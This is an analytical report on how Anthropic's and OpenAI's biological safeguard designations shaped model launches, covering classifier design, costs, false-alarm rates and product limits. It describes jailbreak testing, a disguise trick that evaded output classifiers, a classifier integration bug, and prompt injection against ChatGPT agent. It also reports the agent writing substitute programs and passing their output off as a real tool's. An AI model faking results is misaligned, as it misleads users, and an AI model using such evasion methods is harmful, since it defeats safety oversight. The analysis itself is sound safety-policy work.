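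Work on Opus 4's safeguards began long before its launch. The most important new one was a set of real-time classifiers that Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, covered their publication on 3 February 2025, three weeks before Sonnet 3.7 and 108 days before Opus 4. By then Anthropic had spent two months letting outsiders attack a prototype on an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the prototype must have been working by early December 2024, more than five months before Opus 4 launched. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. None succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

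Anthropic therefore had the basic method well before it needed it. In the spring, it still had to make the classifiers cheap and accurate enough for paying customers and show that the finished system worked. In its report on the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic cited large-scale attacks on earlier versions of the classifiers and tests it had "recently performed" on versions close to release. If any of this work threatened to delay the launch, it was probably these final tests.

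Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) is the fullest inside account of the effort. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, and later led the rewrite that produced its third version. He explained that making a model hard to jailbreak required many teams with different managers and priorities. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, keep those systems fast and cheap to run, and update them whenever the classifiers changed. Others had to handle complaints about wrongly blocked questions, decide which customers deserved exemptions, and get partner companies to run the same filters. Many of the people involved were busy with other work and had their own opinions about what was dangerous.

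Karnofsky thought that Anthropic would not have reached this level of protection without something very much like the policy, but he was "pretty uncertain" whether the result was worth all the energy and priority it had received. His doubts are good evidence that the designation was burdensome, since he helped run the effort and had good reason to present it as a clear success. But he did not claim that it delayed Opus 4. The engineers who run Anthropic's customer-facing systems presumably also had to get the new models ready for launch, so some interference is likely. His account does not show whether this set the launch back by days or weeks, or only took up some engineers' evenings.

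Some staff believed that ASL-3 required Anthropic to stop even its own skilled employees, with authorised access to the weights, from stealing them. Karnofsky considered this unrealistic "for the amount of time we ended up having". That suggests that the time available limited what the safeguards could achieve, and that the company did not extend the schedule to meet the most ambitious reading of the standard. He also did not think the old policy had made people sacrifice every other objective for its safety goals, and he was glad it hadn't.

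This role is more modest than the original idea of such policies implied. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a reader quoted Karnofsky's earlier work on such commitments: "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development". Karnofsky replied that his writing had always relied on government action and had allowed for exceptions when competitors did not follow the same rules. In the essay itself, he doubted that such a policy would lead any frontier company to slow down significantly on its own.

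There is less evidence of long preparation at OpenAI, and some evidence of the opposite. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarises an April 2025 Financial Times report that the company had cut safety testing from months to days. The Financial Times had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3 because OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes one current tester who called the change "reckless". OpenAI disputed this account and said its safety practices were rigorous.

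The dates in the GPT-5 system card fit this account of o3. The story appeared on 11 April, eight days after the date on o3's helpful-only version and five days before the launch. If the company shortened its testing when it was in a hurry, as the story describes, it seems unlikely to have quietly added weeks to its schedule for biological safeguards.

The report makes a hidden delay at OpenAI less likely, though more so for testing than for the safeguards themselves. It covered the time for testing models, whereas filters and monitoring systems are engineering projects that a company can start before the model exists. OpenAI's trial of its safeguards on o3 was preparation of this kind. The report also came out before the second version of the Preparedness Framework and three months before the first High designation. Shorter testing is not always worse, since automated tests can cover more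 in a day than they could in 2023.

These launches may also show less delay than the policies could cause because the companies decide for themselves which models to designate, and they know roughly what each designation will require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes the incentive this creates: if reaching a threshold means very expensive safeguards or a pause, the company has a reason not to declare that a model has reached it. In 2025 most of the safeguards were already working, so the burden of designation was manageable. The decision-makers would have been under much greater pressure not to designate a model if doing so had meant waiting six months.

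When Anthropic began to plan for ASL-4, Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities, or that its safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He did not think the company could meet ASL-4's security requirements in time without pausing development, possibly for years. He did not think the pressure had led it to make any unreasonable decisions.

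## Models released together under different safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI assign safeguards to individual models, so a single launch can include models with different protections. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day but put only Opus 4 under ASL-3. OpenAI's biological safeguards covered only some of the models in GPT-5, which most users saw as a single product.

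### Why Sonnet 4 stayed at the lower level

Anthropic had prepared the stronger protections for its "next, most advanced model", Opus 4, which would probably have had them whatever its test scores. The tests mattered more for Sonnet 4, because Anthropic could release it under ASL-2 only after ruling out that it had reached the threshold.

Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 had not improved enough in the relevant abilities to need ASL-3. The creative biology test in the table has questions about how to engineer harmless organisms in unusual ways.

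| Test | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in planning to obtain a weapon | 1.53 times | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| First virology task | none given | 55% | 83% |
| Second virology task | none given | 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 18 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Creative biology | 41% | 37% | 45% |

Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differed most on the first virology task and in the planning trial. In the trial, people using Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, 21 points below those using Opus 4. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned both models and found Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly below Opus 4.

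The evidence for exempting Sonnet 4 had some gaps. The planning trial used an early version of the model that was probably less capable than the one Anthropic released. The trial was also as small as the one for Opus 4, and the margin of error for its uplift estimate ran from 0.8 to 4.4 times, with the upper end well above the acceptable limit of 2.8.

Anthropic had aimed to rule out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4, but the model also scored above the 50% rule-out mark on both virology tasks, so neither task ruled it out. Anthropic noted only that Sonnet 4 was below the 80% mark. Opus 4 was also below that mark on the second task, where it scored less than nine points higher than Sonnet 4. In its report on the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach" the thresholds of concern, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 63.5%.

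The exemption still seems reasonable, because Sonnet 4 was much closer to its predecessor than to Opus 4 in both the expert testing and the planning trial. But the decision was less clear-cut than Anthropic's wording suggests. Wrongly exempting Sonnet 4 would probably have done little harm, since the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues later found little or no benefit to novices, even with access to Opus 4.

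### Safety restrictions and price tiers

Anthropic offered Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 to paying subscribers but only Sonnet 4 to free users, according to its launch post. It had also made Claude 3 Sonnet free and reserved Claude 3 Opus for subscribers in 2024, long before any model had ASL-3 protections, so the split does not by itself show that Anthropic restricted Opus 4 for safety reasons.

The prices were also consistent with those of earlier Opus and Sonnet models, according to Anthropic. Developers paid $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Opus 4, and $3 and $15 for Sonnet 4. A token is a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Because an Opus 4 answer cost five times as much as a Sonnet 4 answer of the same length, Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to keep Opus 4 off the free plan.

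The designation was more likely to affect sales through cloud companies, because ASL-3 also requires safeguards on partners' platforms. If the filters had not been ready there, Anthropic could have sold Opus 4 only through its own service for the first few weeks. But AWS's *Anthropic's Claude 4 foundation models now in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) announced both models on Amazon's platform on launch day, and Anthropic listed both on Google's. Anthropic reported that its real-time filters worked consistently across these platforms, although some of its other monitoring differed in technical detail.

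The split therefore changed how biology questions were handled, but probably did not change plans, prices or platforms. Oddly, paying users faced the stricter filters, while anyone with a free account could use a model without them. That is acceptable only if Sonnet 4 was too weak to help much with a biological weapon.

Programmers lost little by choosing Sonnet 4, the less restricted model. It scored 72.7% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, while Opus 4 scored 72.5%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude 4 with new safety measures targeting CBRN misuse*. GitHub planned to build its new coding agent on Sonnet 4. The two models were almost equal on this widely used coding test but differed by 28 points on a virology task, so a model's general reputation is a poor guide to the protections it needs.

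### Which parts of GPT-5 had the biological safeguards

In ChatGPT, a program called a router selects which GPT-5 model answers each question, based on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, whether the answer needs tools, and any explicit request such as "think hard about this". Once a user reaches a usage limit, smaller versions of the models answer instead. The table shows which models OpenAI named when it described its biological safeguards.

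| Model | Role | Named as covered |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | Reasoning model for harder problems | Yes |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | The same model with extra computation run in parallel | Yes |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | Smaller reasoning model | Yes |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | Smallest reasoning model, for developers | No |
| gpt-5-main | Fast model for most questions | No |
| gpt-5-main-mini | Smaller fast model | No |

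OpenAI did not say why it left out the last three models, and they may have had some other biological filter that it did not describe. But it named only the covered models in its accounts of safety training, monitoring, account bans and developer access, so the other three probably had only the general safety training that OpenAI gave the whole family.

OpenAI had not designated GPT-4o or GPT-4.1-nano, so leaving out their replacements, gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking-nano, was consistent with its earlier decisions. A difficult test of health conversations gives a rough comparison of the models, though giving medical advice is a very different task from helping to make a weapon. The fast model, gpt-5-main, scored 25.5%, below the 31.6% of o3, which OpenAI had also not designated. The two larger reasoning models, gpt-5-thinking-mini and gpt-5-thinking, scored 40.3% and 46.2%.

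Suppose a ChatGPT user asks how to grow a particular virus. If the router sends the question to gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI's monitoring system checks the user's message, any use of outside tools and the final answer. If the router classifies the question as simple and sends it to gpt-5-main, a weaker model answers, apparently without those checks. The router sorts questions by difficulty rather than danger. Dangerous questions are often difficult, since the help that a weapons maker lacks is usually hard to provide, but a dangerous question can look easy. If it goes to gpt-5-main, the main protections are that model's safety training and limited knowledge.

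OpenAI designated gpt-5-thinking as High and did not separately announce the same designation for the mini version, but it monitored both in the same way. This was sensible because a user could otherwise have reached the larger model's usage limit and then continued with a capable reasoning model that nobody was monitoring. OpenAI also planned to merge GPT-5's fast and reasoning abilities into a single model, so the router would no longer be able to send requests to an unmonitored part of the system.

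### How long the weaker models stayed exempt

Sonnet models stayed at the baseline for only four more months. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, which summarises the system card for each release, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3 in September 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). The model performed slightly better than Opus 4.1, the August update to Opus 4, on several biological tests, and Anthropic could not clearly rule out that it needed the higher protections.

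Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's smallest and fastest class of models, followed in October under ASL-2. Anthropic tested it to confirm that it did not need ASL-3. It did worse than Sonnet 4 in most categories, and in the one evaluation where it did slightly better, it was still clearly below the models with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic offered both Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 through its own app, its developer service, and the Amazon and Google clouds, so, as with the first split, the safety level did not affect where customers could get the model.

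Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, all with ASL-3 protections. Later in 2026, under its rewritten policy, it began classifying models by a threshold called CB-1, which is close to the old CBRN-3 threshold but covers only known chemical and biological weapons. It has treated every later Opus and Sonnet model as reaching CB-1, and did the same with Haiku 5.5 in October 2026.

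| Class of model | Last release with baseline protections | First release with heightened protections |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | Opus 4, May 2025 |
| Sonnet | Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 |
| Haiku | Haiku 4.5, October 2025 | Haiku 5.5, October 2026 |

In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had extra filters, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a limited set of partners working on defensive cybersecurity and biology. When a filter flagged a request to Fable 5 in one of Anthropic's apps, the app sent the request to the latest Opus model and told the user which model had answered.

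Anthropic said it had made Fable 5's filters broad and hard to evade "in order to launch Fable more quickly", and would reduce false alarms later. This is an unusually clear statement that Anthropic accepted more refusals of harmless questions to release its best model sooner. The filters also covered cybersecurity, attempts to copy the model and work on frontier AI, so biology was only part of the reason for them.

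Anthropic gave all its autumn 2026 models CB-1 protections, so the baseline exemption no longer applied. Opus 5.5 received broader biological safeguards than Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which also restrict some legitimate research that could be misused. Sonnet 5.5 scored close to Opus 5.5 on three tests related to known weapons, but Anthropic gave it the narrower safeguards because it judged the model much weaker at the research needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic had nevertheless concluded that none of the three models crossed its higher threshold for that ability. Customers could therefore get fewer biological restrictions by choosing a weaker model.

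### Whether to split a family

Applying different safeguards to models in the same family limits the drawbacks of a precaution. Filters block some harmless questions and use extra computing power. If Anthropic had also applied them to Sonnet 4, its free users would have been affected without good evidence that the model was dangerous. A less restricted model is also useful to people whom the filters block by mistake. A biologist whose legitimate question Opus 4 refused could try Sonnet 4, and Fable 5 later made a similar switch automatically. An attacker could also switch models, but would get only the weaker model's help.

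A small measurement error could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. A company can reduce that risk by testing more people, repeating the tests on the final version, or requiring a wide margin before it exempts a model. Anthropic planned further work on the Sonnet 4 trial but released the model first, saying it did not expect the results to change its decision.

A decision to exempt one model from stricter safeguards can also be used to justify exempting the next. Anthropic kept Haiku 4.5 at ASL-2 partly because it mostly scored below Sonnet 4, which was already released at that level. If the tests had underestimated Sonnet 4, the comparison would have repeated the error for Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also compared Haiku 4.5 with its ASL-3 models and with the threshold itself, which reduces this concern.

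Smaller models also sometimes outperform larger ones. In OpenAI's simulated network attacks, gpt-5-thinking-mini did noticeably better than gpt-5-thinking, probably because the larger model tended to stop sooner. A year later, Haiku 5.5 beat Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, although it struggled to use those predictions to design new ones. These are isolated results, and neither shows that a small model was better at helping someone make a weapon, but they are a good reason to test each model directly instead of inferring its safety from its size or price.

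The benefit of exempting a weaker model also depends on how soon its successors will need the stronger protections. Anthropic released the first Haiku model with heightened protections a year after the last exempt one, so the exemption spared users a good deal of unnecessary filtering. Sonnet 4's exemption spared them much less, because putting it under ASL-3 would have extended the protections to Sonnet models only four months earlier. That seems a modest burden in exchange for removing the doubt about two virology scores, provided that Anthropic had enough computing capacity to run the filters for its free users.

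## The filters added around the models, and their cost

A company can add filters to a model without delaying the launch only if the filters are cheap enough to run and rarely block harmless questions. Anthropic says its first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, its chat service. A model launched with that prototype would have been of little use. A few months later, Anthropic released Opus 4 with a version it expected to affect only a narrow range of traffic.

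### How Anthropic's classifiers work

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because their training starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what users may and may not get help with. For Opus 4, Anthropic sorted uses into three categories: prohibited, clearly permitted, and possibly legitimate but also relevant to making a weapon. In a published example about chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry counts as harmless and purifying restricted chemicals as harmful. The list needs permitted topics because a classifier trained only on forbidden ones tends to block anything that resembles them.

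Language models then write the training examples. In the method Anthropic published in early 2025, a helpful-only model writes questions for each category and answers them. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and a model invents further attacks. Anthropic also adds a large pool of harmless questions, which it collected from contractors rather than from customers' conversations.

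Anthropic uses these examples to train two classifiers, which are also language models. The input classifier checks the user's prompt. The output classifier checks Claude's answer as it appears and estimates, after every token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set limit, the system cuts the answer off. Users can therefore watch an answer appear without waiting for the whole text to be checked.

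The output classifier is hard to train because a harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences. Each training label applies to a whole answer, but the classifier has to evaluate it before it is complete. Anthropic first trains the classifier on its estimate of harm at each token, then gradually shifts to the highest estimate so far. In use, the highest estimate determines whether the system stops an answer, since a stop can't be reversed, but training on it from the start can be unstable.

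Anthropic also runs offline monitors on finished conversations. These can be slower and more accurate because no user is waiting for them. They can't stop an answer the user has already received, but they can reveal jailbreaks that the real-time classifiers missed, and they show how often those classifiers block harmless conversations.

When an attacker or a researcher seeking one of Anthropic's rewards gets past the filters, Anthropic can use a language model to write many variations of the successful attack, then retrain a classifier to block them. Anthropic found that this worked well against similar attacks and less well against different ones. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that adjustments to the classifiers often take one to ten days. If an attack exposes a basic flaw in the design, the fix could take weeks or months.

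Ten days is fast enough only if attackers need help for much longer. Anthropic expected a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it focused on universal jailbreaks and did not try to block every isolated fact. It acknowledged that its protection was weaker against someone who could get a useful plan in one short session and carry it out without further help.

The classifiers on Opus 4 initially covered only biological weapons, although the CBRN-3 threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic was still considering whether to add some of the other three. When it launched Sonnet 4.5 in September, Anthropic described the filters as covering all four. Starting with one subject probably made the May launch easier, since a narrower filter takes less time to test and catches fewer harmless questions.

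### OpenAI's two monitors

OpenAI described a two-stage filter for ChatGPT agent. A fast topic classifier first checks whether a piece of text is about biology. If it is, the text goes to a slower reasoning monitor, a language model that works through each case before classifying it. The monitor determines where the agent's reply belongs in OpenAI's classification of biological threats, and therefore whether the user may see it.

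The classification has three main levels. Weaponisation covers help with almost no legitimate purpose, such as evading the screening of DNA orders. High-risk dual use covers practical help with designing, altering, growing or deploying an agent that can replicate itself, even if the user is working on a vaccine. Low-risk dual use covers general explanations that would not let anyone carry out an experiment.

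OpenAI trained the model behind ChatGPT agent to refuse weaponisation requests and to keep its answers on dual-use subjects general. The two-stage system runs on all of the agent's traffic and is meant to catch replies that get past this training. OpenAI also scans conversations for signs of misuse, has specialists review some of them, and bans users who try to make a biological threat.

OpenAI reported the monitors' accuracy as recall, the share of relevant cases that a filter flags, and precision, the share of flagged cases that are relevant. A filter that flagged everything would have perfect recall but very low precision.

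| Monitor | What it had to detect | Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology | Sample resembling ordinary traffic | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Weaponisation or high-risk help | Deliberately difficult biology cases | 0.838 | 0.647 |

OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology messages and accepted more false alarms in return. OpenAI did not give biology's real share of traffic, so this example assumes 5%. Out of 100,000 messages, the classifier would then sort them as follows.

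| | Sent to the reasoning monitor | Not sent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 4,800 | 200 | 5,000 |
| Other subjects | 1,713 | 93,287 | 95,000 |
| Total | 6,513 | 93,487 | 100,000 |

The slow reasoning monitor would check about 6.5% of all traffic, including about 1.7 percentage points unrelated to biology. These false alarms use computing power but don't block anyone, because the monitor still has to assess them. The 200 missed messages matter more because they never reach the monitor. Most would probably be harmless, but an attacker would try to word a dangerous request so that it didn't look like biology. The 96% figure comes from ordinary traffic, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier catches disguised requests.

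The reasoning monitor's figures look worse because its test was much harder. OpenAI built the test from jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and from cases on the border between high-risk and low-risk help, which biology experts labelled by hand. For every 1,000 dangerous replies in material like this, the monitor would catch 838, miss 162 and wrongly flag about 457 harmless replies. Its error rates on typical conversations are presumably much lower, but OpenAI did not report them.

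If misses were random, a monitor with a 16% miss rate would still be a serious obstacle to someone who needed many answers. The chance of getting five dangerous replies in a row past it would be about one in 9,000. But a trick that works once will often work again, which is why both companies were so concerned about universal jailbreaks.

### False alarms and computing costs

The early 2025 paper that described Anthropic's prototype also described an improved research version that was far more practical. Anthropic built it from a smaller model, gave it a much longer list of permitted topics and reset its thresholds. With the classifiers, Claude blocked 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, compared with 14% without them. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. They added 23.7%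 to the cost of running the model.

Those results covered only chemical weapons. When Anthropic applied the same method to the broader CBRN constitution from the prototype, the false-alarm rate was about 1.74%, more than four times as high. The two constitutions also differed in ways other than breadth, but the gap suggests that Anthropic avoided many false alarms by limiting the Opus 4 filters to biology.

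Anthropic published no such figures for the filters it launched with Opus 4. It wrote that they added "only moderate compute overhead" and that it had greatly reduced false positives since the research phase. It also disclosed that the production classifiers were smaller than those people had attacked in its large public test, and that it had aimed for fewer false alarms, which might make the filters less robust. The public test had also used questions about chemical weapons, whereas the launch filters covered biological ones. In reducing compute and false alarms enough to launch the filters, Anthropic had therefore moved away from the version for which it had the most evidence.

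Later figures allow a rough estimate of how often the filters wrongly blocked traffic at launch. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that it had cut false positives tenfold since first describing the classifiers and by half since Opus 4. If the starting point was the 0.38 figure, the filters on Opus 4 wrongly blocked a little under 0.08% of traffic at launch. That is close to the 0.073% Anthropic published in January 2026 for what it called its last-generation system.

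The January paper introduced a much cheaper replacement. Attackers had learned to disguise answers, for instance by getting Claude to call chemicals food flavourings, so the output classifier did not flag them. Anthropic responded with an "exchange" classifier that reads the prompt and the answer together. This was harder to evade but cost 50% more to run, so Anthropic put a cheaper classifier in front of it that passes on only suspicious conversations.

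In the final version, the first screen is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of numbers Claude has already computed while writing its answer. In Anthropic's example, based on open models from Google, a probe needs about 20,000 times less arithmetic per token than even a small separate classifier. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight.

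| Anthropic's system | Computing cost, with last generation = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The most impressive result is the fall in the amount of computing the filters need. The vulnerability rates for the three newer systems are based on only two, five and one discoveries, so they are weak evidence of which is safest. Refusals fell by about a third compared with the last-generation system. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a larger drop, 87%, because it compares the newest system with the 0.38 figure from early 2025.

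According to the same announcement, the newest system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed for Opus 4 traffic. If that is 3.5% of what the previous generation added, the older filters would have added nearly 30%. Both numbers are rounded, but this estimate is close enough to the 23.7% from early 2025 to suggest that "moderate" meant about a quarter more computing when Opus 4 launched. Anthropic kept its usual Opus prices, so it presumably paid for this itself. The same filters would have added proportionally more to a cheaper model such as Sonnet 4, which gave Anthropic another reason to exempt it.

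OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 report the monitors' accuracy but not their running costs. OpenAI screens by topic and sends everything it recognises as biology to the expensive monitor, even when it is harmless, while Anthropic's probe checks for signs of harm in any conversation. Anthropic's approach should cost less for a company whose users ask many ordinary biology questions.

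Average refusal rates also don't show which users are refused most. If 5% of Claude's traffic were biology and every refusal fell there, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the filters blocked one biology request in a hundred. Researchers in fields close to weapons work would be blocked far more often, unless they had an exemption. Anthropic found in its 2025 tests that false alarms rose more for chemistry questions than for general traffic. It also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. From Sonnet 4.5 onwards, users could continue a blocked conversation with Sonnet 4, which made false alarms less annoying but left users with a weaker model.

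### Reusing the filters at the next launch

A company can reuse much of its work on these filters when it launches another model. It has already decided what to block, collected and labeled examples, trained the classifiers, and made them fast and reliable enough for live traffic. It still has to connect the filters to the new model, train that model to follow the same rules, and try to break the combined system, but it can do much of this while preparing the rest of the launch.

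When OpenAI launched GPT-5, three weeks after ChatGPT agent, it placed the agent's two monitors around gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini. It "did not conduct additional testing on these mitigations", and the GPT-5 system card reprints the agent's accuracy figures. Outside testers did attack GPT-5 with versions of the monitors running, so OpenAI had some evidence about the whole system, but it did not measure the monitors' error rates again.

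Skipping those measurements saved time and was partly reasonable, because the monitors classify text, and dangerous instructions look much the same whichever model writes them. But precision also depends on what users ask about. In the example above, the topic classifier wrongly flags 1.8% of messages on other subjects. If it performed the same on GPT-5's traffic but only 2% of that traffic was about biology, precision would fall from 74% to 52%.

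OpenAI also trained GPT-5, unlike earlier models, to give safe, general answers to many risky questions instead of refusing outright. This is more useful to legitimate users, but it probably produces more replies near the border between acceptable and dangerous detail, where the reasoning monitor had performed worst. A new test on a few thousand GPT-5 conversations would have shown whether this mattered, and could have been done quickly.

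Even a good classifier can fail if engineers integrate it incorrectly. In Anthropic's test of its prototype, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced this to a mistake in the surrounding software, which let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Developers could not detect such a fault from an earlier product's error rates, so they have to repeat some testing at every launch.

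Reusing filters leaves less work for later launches, so the first launch of a designated model is the most likely to be delayed. Products that share filters also share their weaknesses, though one fix can protect them all.

OpenAI kept building on this approach in 2026. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes the model's safeguards as "similar to previous models in this series", with additions for cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) covers three models. OpenAI treated all three as High in biology and adapted the safeguards to each. NeuralTrust, an AI security company, reports that GPT-5.6 kept the two-stage monitoring and that its two larger models gained classifiers that read their internal activity. If that activity looks harmful, the system pauses the answer while another check determines whether to continue.

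Classifiers of this type take little compute to run but are harder to transfer to a new model. Anthropic's probe uses numbers from inside one model, so a new model needs a new probe. Training a probe takes far less work than building the whole system, especially since Anthropic can reuse the examples, but it cannot start until a version of the new model exists.

Despite years of work on filters, developers still have to choose between blocking too much and blocking too little. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the largest GPT-5.6 model answered 99% of safe biology prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models on the test refused over 90%. This suggests that the tested version leaned towards answering, though the released version may have done better.

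By contrast, Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. Because the model could help with advanced biological research, a filter aimed at known weapons was no longer enough, and Anthropic had to decide which legitimate science to block as well. Anthropic says it had been improving the safeguards for months before the launch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for better filters would have delayed general access by "weeks or months".

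Anthropic's earlier explanation for Fable 5's broad filters also covered cybersecurity and other subjects, whereas this one links the avoided delay to biology. Anthropic reported at launch that all of Fable 5's filters together triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, so they had little effect on most users, but biologists lost nearly all of the new model's improvements over its predecessor. In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution with more detailed exceptions and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%.

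The improvement mainly helped students, doctors and people with everyday health questions. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* still advises against using the model for professional biology research or drug development. It also says that Anthropic charges for requests that the biology filter blocks before Claude has written anything, and that the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. A researcher whose harmless question triggers the filter may therefore pay for both the blocked request and the weaker model's answer.

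## What the designation changed in ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent, launched on 17 July 2025, was the first product OpenAI had designated as High in biology. OpenAI gave reasons other than the designation for most of the limits on the product and its release, and gave no reason for a few. At launch, the agent could not remember a user's earlier conversations, its programs had little access to the internet, and it stopped working on some websites if the user looked away. Subscribers on different plans got it at different times, and Europeans had to wait.

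### Restrictions by stated cause

ChatGPT agent combined two earlier OpenAI products. Operator could click and type on websites, while deep research read many online sources and wrote long reports. OpenAI added a terminal, which runs programs from typed commands, and let users connect the agent to their email and files. This mix of tools created a risk unrelated to weapons, called prompt injection. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page may obey them, for instance by sending the user's private data to the attacker.

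| Limit at launch | Cause OpenAI gave |
|---|---|
| Refusal of weapons requests, and only general answers on dual-use biology | Biology |
| Monitoring of all traffic for dangerous biology | Biology |
| Review and banning of users who seek a biological weapon | Biology |
| Memory turned off | Prompt injection |
| Restricted network access from the terminal | Prompt injection |
| Watch Mode, which makes the user supervise some tasks | Prompt injection, mistakes, harmful requests |
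| User must approve purchases, emails and similar actions | Prompt injection, mistakes |
| Refusal of bank transfers | Mistakes, harmful requests |
| Later access for Plus and Team subscribers | High demand |
| Monthly message limits | None |
| Later access in Europe | None |

The biological restrictions mainly affected what the agent would write. To test the safety training, OpenAI compared the agent with o4-mini, a reasoning model without the high-risk biological designation. On difficult prompts from testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, o4-mini gave unsafe answers 22% of the time and the agent 12%. On a sample of risky prompts resembling real traffic, the figures were 9.5% and 3.1%.

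The agent gave virologists who wanted detailed protocols less help than it could have. But OpenAI kept the web browsers and research function that had made the agent more worrying than o3. SecureBio had found the agent stronger than o3 mainly at finding and combining many sources. OpenAI also kept the running display of the agent's work. It recognised that disallowed information might briefly appear there, but expected it to contain too little usable detail to cause harm.

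OpenAI gave convincing reasons for turning off memory and restricting the terminal. A hostile web page could trick an agent with memory into revealing what the user had told ChatGPT months earlier. The terminal could only download images, certain datasets and related information, which made it much less useful for sending out stolen data.

OpenAI's tests suggest that these precautions were necessary. In the hardest test, an attack succeeded only if the agent searched for private information and then leaked it. The agent resisted 67% of these attacks, compared with 75% for the version of Operator based on o3. These figures cover the model alone, without the filters around it, but they would have given OpenAI good reason to turn off memory even if the model had no biological capabilities.

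Watch Mode came from Operator, which had no High designation. It paused the agent on sensitive sites, such as email or bank accounts, if the user became inactive or left the conversation. OpenAI also listed Watch Mode as a protection against harmful requests, which could in principle include biological ones, but its examples were about privacy, gambling, regulated goods and money. Watch Mode also relied on the user to supervise the agent, which is a poor defence when the user is the attacker.

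A restriction can reduce biological risk even if OpenAI adopted it for another reason. When SecureBio asked the agent to use a protein-design tool, the agent could not install or run it, so it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's. OpenAI did not explain the failure, but the terminal's limited network access may have contributed.

### Who got access, and when

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) promised access to Pro subscribers ($200 a month) by the end of launch day, to Plus ($20 a month) and Team subscribers over the next few days, and to Enterprise and Education customers in the following weeks. Plus and Team access was soon delayed. OpenAI attributed the delay to "higher-than-expected demand" and promised to start on the following Monday, according to BGR's *Demand For ChatGPT Agent Is So High* (2025). On 24 July, OpenAI announced that it had finished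 the rollout to Pro, Plus and Team and apologised for the delay, according to BGR's *New ChatGPT Agent AI Is Now Available To Plus Users Worldwide* (2025). Enterprise and Education customers got access on 8 August, according to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025).

High demand made some customers wait longer than OpenAI had planned. The biological monitors covered all of the agent's traffic from the start, so the later groups were not waiting for OpenAI to build them. The slow start may have made it easier to review suspicious accounts, though OpenAI did not mention this. Giving access first to customers who paid $200 a month would also make little sense as a biological precaution, since paying more is not evidence of good intentions.

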